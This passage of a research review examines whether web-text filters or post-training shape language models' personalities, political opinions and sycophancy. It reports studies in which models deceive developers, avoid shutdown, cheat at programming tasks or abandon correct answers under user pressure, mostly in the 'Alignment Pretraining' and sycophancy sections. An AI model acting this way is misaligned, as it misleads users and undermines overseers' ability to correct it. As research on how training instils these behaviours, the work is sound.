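The shift seems to depend on the model recognising the test. Given five random statements, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that a single statement came from such a survey had about the same effect as showing it five, so the model probably wasn't just keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones. A general tendency to agree with statements can't fully explain the result, because when Salecha and colleagues reversed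 the wording of every statement, the shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations only to 0.54.

All eight models had already been post-trained, so the experiment can't separate the influence of training text from that of raters. Newer and larger models shifted more, but they differ from older ones in both their training text and their raters.

The closest thing to a base-model comparison comes from Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave another Big Five questionnaire to six small base models and to the post-trained version of each, then used the trait scores to predict which kind of model had produced them. One extra standard deviation of openness multiplied the odds of a post-trained model by about 4.4, and one of agreeableness by about 2.1. One of neuroticism cut those odds by 70 percent. Extraversion and conscientiousness made no clear difference. (The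 paper also describes these results as gaps of 1.5, 0.5 and 1 standard deviations between the two kinds of model, but its regression measures odds, so the direction is more certain than the size.)

Post-trained models gave more admirable answers than base models on three traits and did not give clearly less admirable answers on any. This suggests that post-training is a cause. But base models answered less consistently. Random answers average out near the middle of the scale, which could hide a weak flattering tendency that pretraining had already produced. Neither study ran the batch-size test on base models.

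### Describing, claiming and acting

A model describes approved behaviour when it correctly identifies what people admire. It claims approved values when it attributes them to itself, for example by agreeing that it is considerate. It acts on those values when it makes considerate choices in a task. Filters aren't needed to explain why a model can describe approved behaviour, because people discuss good and bad conduct in all kinds of writing, and nearly any large collection of text would teach it. The hypothesis about audience-approval filters concerns what models claim and how they act.

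Some tests of social desirability mainly measure whether a model knows which answers are flattering. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine post-trained models play 50 invented people with known personalities. The models filled in a questionnaire twice for each person, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. On ordinary rating scales, the answers were much more flattering the second time. A model that can do this may still never flatter itself without the instruction.

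Okada and colleagues also built a questionnaire that makes it harder for respondents to flatter themselves. It has 30 pairs of statements, and respondents choose the one in each pair that fits them better. The two statements concern different traits but are almost equally desirable, with an average gap of 0.03 on a nine-point scale, so neither choice makes the respondent look much better. This format greatly reduced the difference between honest and flattering answers, and the answers still mostly reflected the invented personalities. It would therefore be useful for comparing models trained on differently filtered text.

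The traits that models reported having were a poor guide to their behaviour in tests by Han and colleagues, who gave 12 post-trained models several tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model chose how many cards to turn over in a gambling game. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then was given the same dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion. Only about 24 percent of the possible links between a self-reported trait and a behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction found in research on people, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

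Instructing a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-reported agreeableness but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to the user. The largest Qwen model was an exception to the general pattern, with self-reported traits and behaviour linked in the expected direction 82 percent of the time, so self-reports may become more informative as models grow.

### Whose opinions models express

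Opinion polls offer a benchmark that personality tests lack, because researchers know how different groups of people answered the same questions. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center's polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options, the similarity between a model and a group is

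similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1).

W is the average number of steps along the scale that the model's answers would have to move to match the group's. Suppose there are four options and everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that always chose the next option, "a fair amount", would have a W of 1 and a similarity of 0.67. One that always chose "not at all" would have a similarity of 0. The researchers averaged these similarities over all the questions.

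These are some of the figures for two OpenAI models, the GPT-3 base model davinci and the post-trained text-davinci-003:

| Group of US adults | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

All four base models in the study came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, and they generally matched less educated groups better. OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberal, well-educated and well-off people. A post-trained model from AI21 stayed closest to the poorest group, so post-training does not always cause this shift.

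This result counts against the idea that a model absorbs the opinions of the people whose writing a filter favours. Reddit votes had helped to select most of GPT-3's training text, and the rebuilt GPT-3 classifier favoured writing from educated, urban areas. Yet davinci's opinions were slightly closer to those of people on low incomes, and the move towards the opinions of educated liberals appeared only in post-trained models. The filter may still have had some influence, since a GPT-3 trained on unfiltered text might have been even further from educated opinion, but nobody has trained one to compare.

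The gaps are also small, and "closest" can mislead. Every group in the table, including liberals, is less similar to text-davinci-003 than to davinci. The model moved towards liberals only in the sense that its similarity to them fell least. On most questions, it put more than 99 percent of the probability on a single option, such as approval of Joe Biden, whereas members of real groups disagree with each other.

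Base models may also have resembled poorer Americans because they spread their answers evenly over the options when they poorly understood a question. A model that does this will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of one group choose the four options, and 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent of another. A model that gives each option 25 percent has a similarity of 0.93 to the first group and 0.72 to the second without expressing any opinion. Santurkar and colleagues found the same patterns when they changed the prompt and the order of the options, but those checks don't rule out this explanation.

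A newer study, *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026), avoids multiple-choice answers. Three base models and their post-trained versions answered 59 economic questions in their own words, in an interview format, and another model sorted the replies into the poll's categories. The base models' answers were closer to the public's than the post-trained models' answers in every comparison. By the measure used above, the base models also beat an even spread of answers in 20 of 21 comparisons, but by a measure that ignores the order of the options, they did so in only 11. Base models therefore contain some information about public opinion, though their margin over an even spread isn't always large.

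When post-trained models played members of groups such as Democrats and Republicans, they tended to exaggerate the differences between groups, which were about twice as large as in the poll. In base models, the differences were about 70 percent as large as in the poll. Yet when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for a direct estimate of how a group would answer, the post-trained models were usually more accurate. They could describe a range of opinion that they didn't reproduce when they answered as individuals. The study confirms that post-training can make a model's answers less like the public's, but it doesn't test whether models' answers still shift towards those of educated liberals.

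Models' estimates still match older people's answers slightly less well than younger people's. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, a 2025 comparison of five post-trained models, the average similarity was 85.1 out of 100 for people aged 18 to 29 and 82.7 for those aged 65 and over. For Claude 3.5, the gap was only 0.4 points. The models were estimating how each group's answers were distributed, so the figures measure how well they can describe those answers.

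### Political content before and after filtering

Another way to look for a filter's influence is to measure the opinions in the training text itself. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), language models sorted samples of several training collections into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all of them:

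| Training collection | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| The Pile (pretraining) | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 2.27 |
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, later and more filtered pretraining | 1.66 |
| Olmo 3, example answers for post-training | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preferred and rejected answers | 4.46 |

Among the pretraining collections, the least curated lean furthest left. If quality filters brought in liberal opinion, the more filtered collections should lean further left instead. The comparison is rough because the collections also draw on different sources, but it doesn't support that explanation. The post-training material has the strongest left lean of all.

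The Olmo 3 base model already took the same side as its post-trained versions on the eight policy issues tested, though less firmly. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared one base model with its post-trained version and similarly concluded that post-training left a partisan structure in place under a shallow layer of neutrality. A weak lean on statements from European voting guides is compatible with the moderate answers that the base models of 2023 gave to American polls.

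Ceron and colleagues also found that a model's stances correlated with those in its training text across the eight issues, at 0.88 on average. But the four pretraining collections correlate with one another at 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. We therefore can't tell from this correlation what any particular collection or filter contributed.

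### Where training changes a model's values

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked four models through both stages. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

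Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, even with datasets that developers use to teach instruction-following rather than opinions. On immigration, a small Llama 3 model became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally after training on WildChat's chatbot conversations. Its rate of neutral answers came close to its peak within the first tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, raised neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive answers by 15. These shifts matched the training data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive.

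Preference training had less effect, which Bhatia and colleagues describe as minimal. That description fits their results for abortion better than those for climate change. No stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, but on climate change one method raised support by 27 points and another by 20. They attribute the generally smaller changes to common datasets, in which the better and worse answers mostly take the same side and differ in length, tone or style. When they created pairs that took opposite sides, one widely used method changed the models' stances substantially.

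The study deliberately excluded pretraining, so its results show how fast fine-tuning can replace a base model's stance, but not where that stance came from. A slight tilt from a web filter would be unlikely to survive fine-tuning on examples that address the question this directly.

Other traits seem to come mainly from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) scored models on many cognitive biases (systematic errors in reasoning and decisions) and checked which models had similar patterns. Pretraining was the main cause of the biases, and the randomness of training added a little variation. For Google's Gemini models, the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to separate. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained.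 The resulting models behaved very much like the released ones on tests such as how often they cheated at a programming task. The researchers attribute this behavior to pretraining and fine-tuning together, and don't extend the finding to other companies' models.

A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that deleting fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Removing self-flattering text from a pretraining collection might work poorly for the same reason, if a trait can also come from text that doesn't display it.

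### Changing the pretraining text

*Alignment Pretraining* provides the most direct evidence that pretraining text can alter a model's later behaviour. It compares four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI. One version had the ordinary text, and one had most discussion of AI removed. The other two had extra machine-written documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs in high-stakes situations behaved badly in one version and well in the other. The researchers then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

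| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in scenarios covered by the extra documents | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The improvement from good examples survived post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the post-trained model that had been trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The harm from bad examples did not last, and after post-training the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. The paper suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make such behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

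This experiment makes it more plausible that a filter could influence a finished model. Removing about 9 percent of the documents lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices by 14 points in the first set of scenarios. But that filter removed text about the behaviour being tested, and the extra documents were even more targeted, with roughly 2,800 of each kind for every scenario they covered. Audience-approval filters are far less targeted. All four versions were also trained mostly on DCLM's filtered web text, so the experiment cannot show how DCLM's classifier affects a model's values.

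The evidence is also limited because the models were small, each version was trained only once, and the tests offered a choice between two written actions. Choosing an action in a scenario is closer to behaviour than filling in a questionnaire, but a model may choose differently when it has tools and a real task.

### Raters as a rival cause

Post-training can produce an approval-seeking manner without any help from web filters, because it rewards answers that raters approve. A common way to model their choices gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

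P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose a warm tone adds 0.5 to an answer's score. Between two equally accurate answers, raters would then choose the warm one 62 percent of the time. That is only a mild preference, but training can magnify it. Common methods reward high scores while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point, and a setting called β controls the strength of the penalty. If training achieved this aim perfectly, it would change the odds of a warm answer as follows:

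odds after = odds before × exp((r_A − r_B) / β).

With β at 0.1, a score difference of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the warm answer by about 148. A model that began with even odds would then choose the warm answer 99.3 percent of the time. If a web filter had doubled the odds to 2 to 1 before preference training, the figure would be 99.7 percent. The filter's effect would be obvious before preference training, when the model would choose the warm answer 67 percent of the time instead of 50, and nearly invisible afterward. Real training stops short of this ideal, but the example shows why a warm manner in an assistant can't be traced to its pretraining text without examining the base model.

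Preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style, so this explanation is stronger for manner than for opinions. Raters who never compare two views on immigration may still compare a friendly answer with a blunt one thousands of times. Raters' backgrounds may also matter. Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's post-trained models resembled the groups that supplied its raters for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. They warn that this doesn't prove a connection, since the raters for the tested models are unknown. Ziems and colleagues add that raters often don't decide which values to reward, because clients and project managers write the raters' instructions.

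Raters can't be the only cause, however, because base models already give in to users. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 snapshots of models taken during the training of 30 open models. In one of their examples, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The researchers supplied the assistant's first answer, that this was wrong, and then had a user reply that it was acceptable. They measured how much more often the model abandoned its answer than it did after a neutral remark, and they also ran every case with the opposite first answer. (The neutral remark is needed because early models change their answers almost at random. One did so 46 percent of the time without any pressure.)

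Before post-training, most of the models already tended to change their answers when the user disagreed. Post-training moved this tendency up or down by a median of 11 percentage points. The stage at which it appeared varied by model. In Olmo 3 7B, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a changed answer by 24 points at the end of the main pretraining stage. This effect grew to 59 points within 2,000 training steps after the developers began mixing in text containing instructions. In Apertus 8B, the effect was 10 points in the base model and 27 after supervised fine-tuning.

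Both jumps followed the introduction of examples of someone following another person's instructions, and neither came from a change in how readers' votes selected web pages. A builder may call a model "base" even though it has already learned from many such examples, so comparing it with the finished assistant doesn't cleanly separate the effects of web text from those of training to assist. A snapshot of the model from before the instruction examples were introduced is better evidence for separating them.

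Even those snapshots don't show that a model is seeking approval, because people in ordinary written conversations often back down when told they are wrong, and a model that predicts text well will reproduce this. Huang and Cai also found that base models poorly predicted which questions the finished model would give in on. A snapshot from the model's own preference training predicted most of that pattern, while another model built from the same base predicted much less. The general readiness to yield can therefore begin in pretraining, while post-training largely determines when it appears.

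To show that an audience-approval filter caused any of this, researchers would need to take two base models that differ only in the filter and test them before and after identical post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* used nearly this design for text about AI, and each model required about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.
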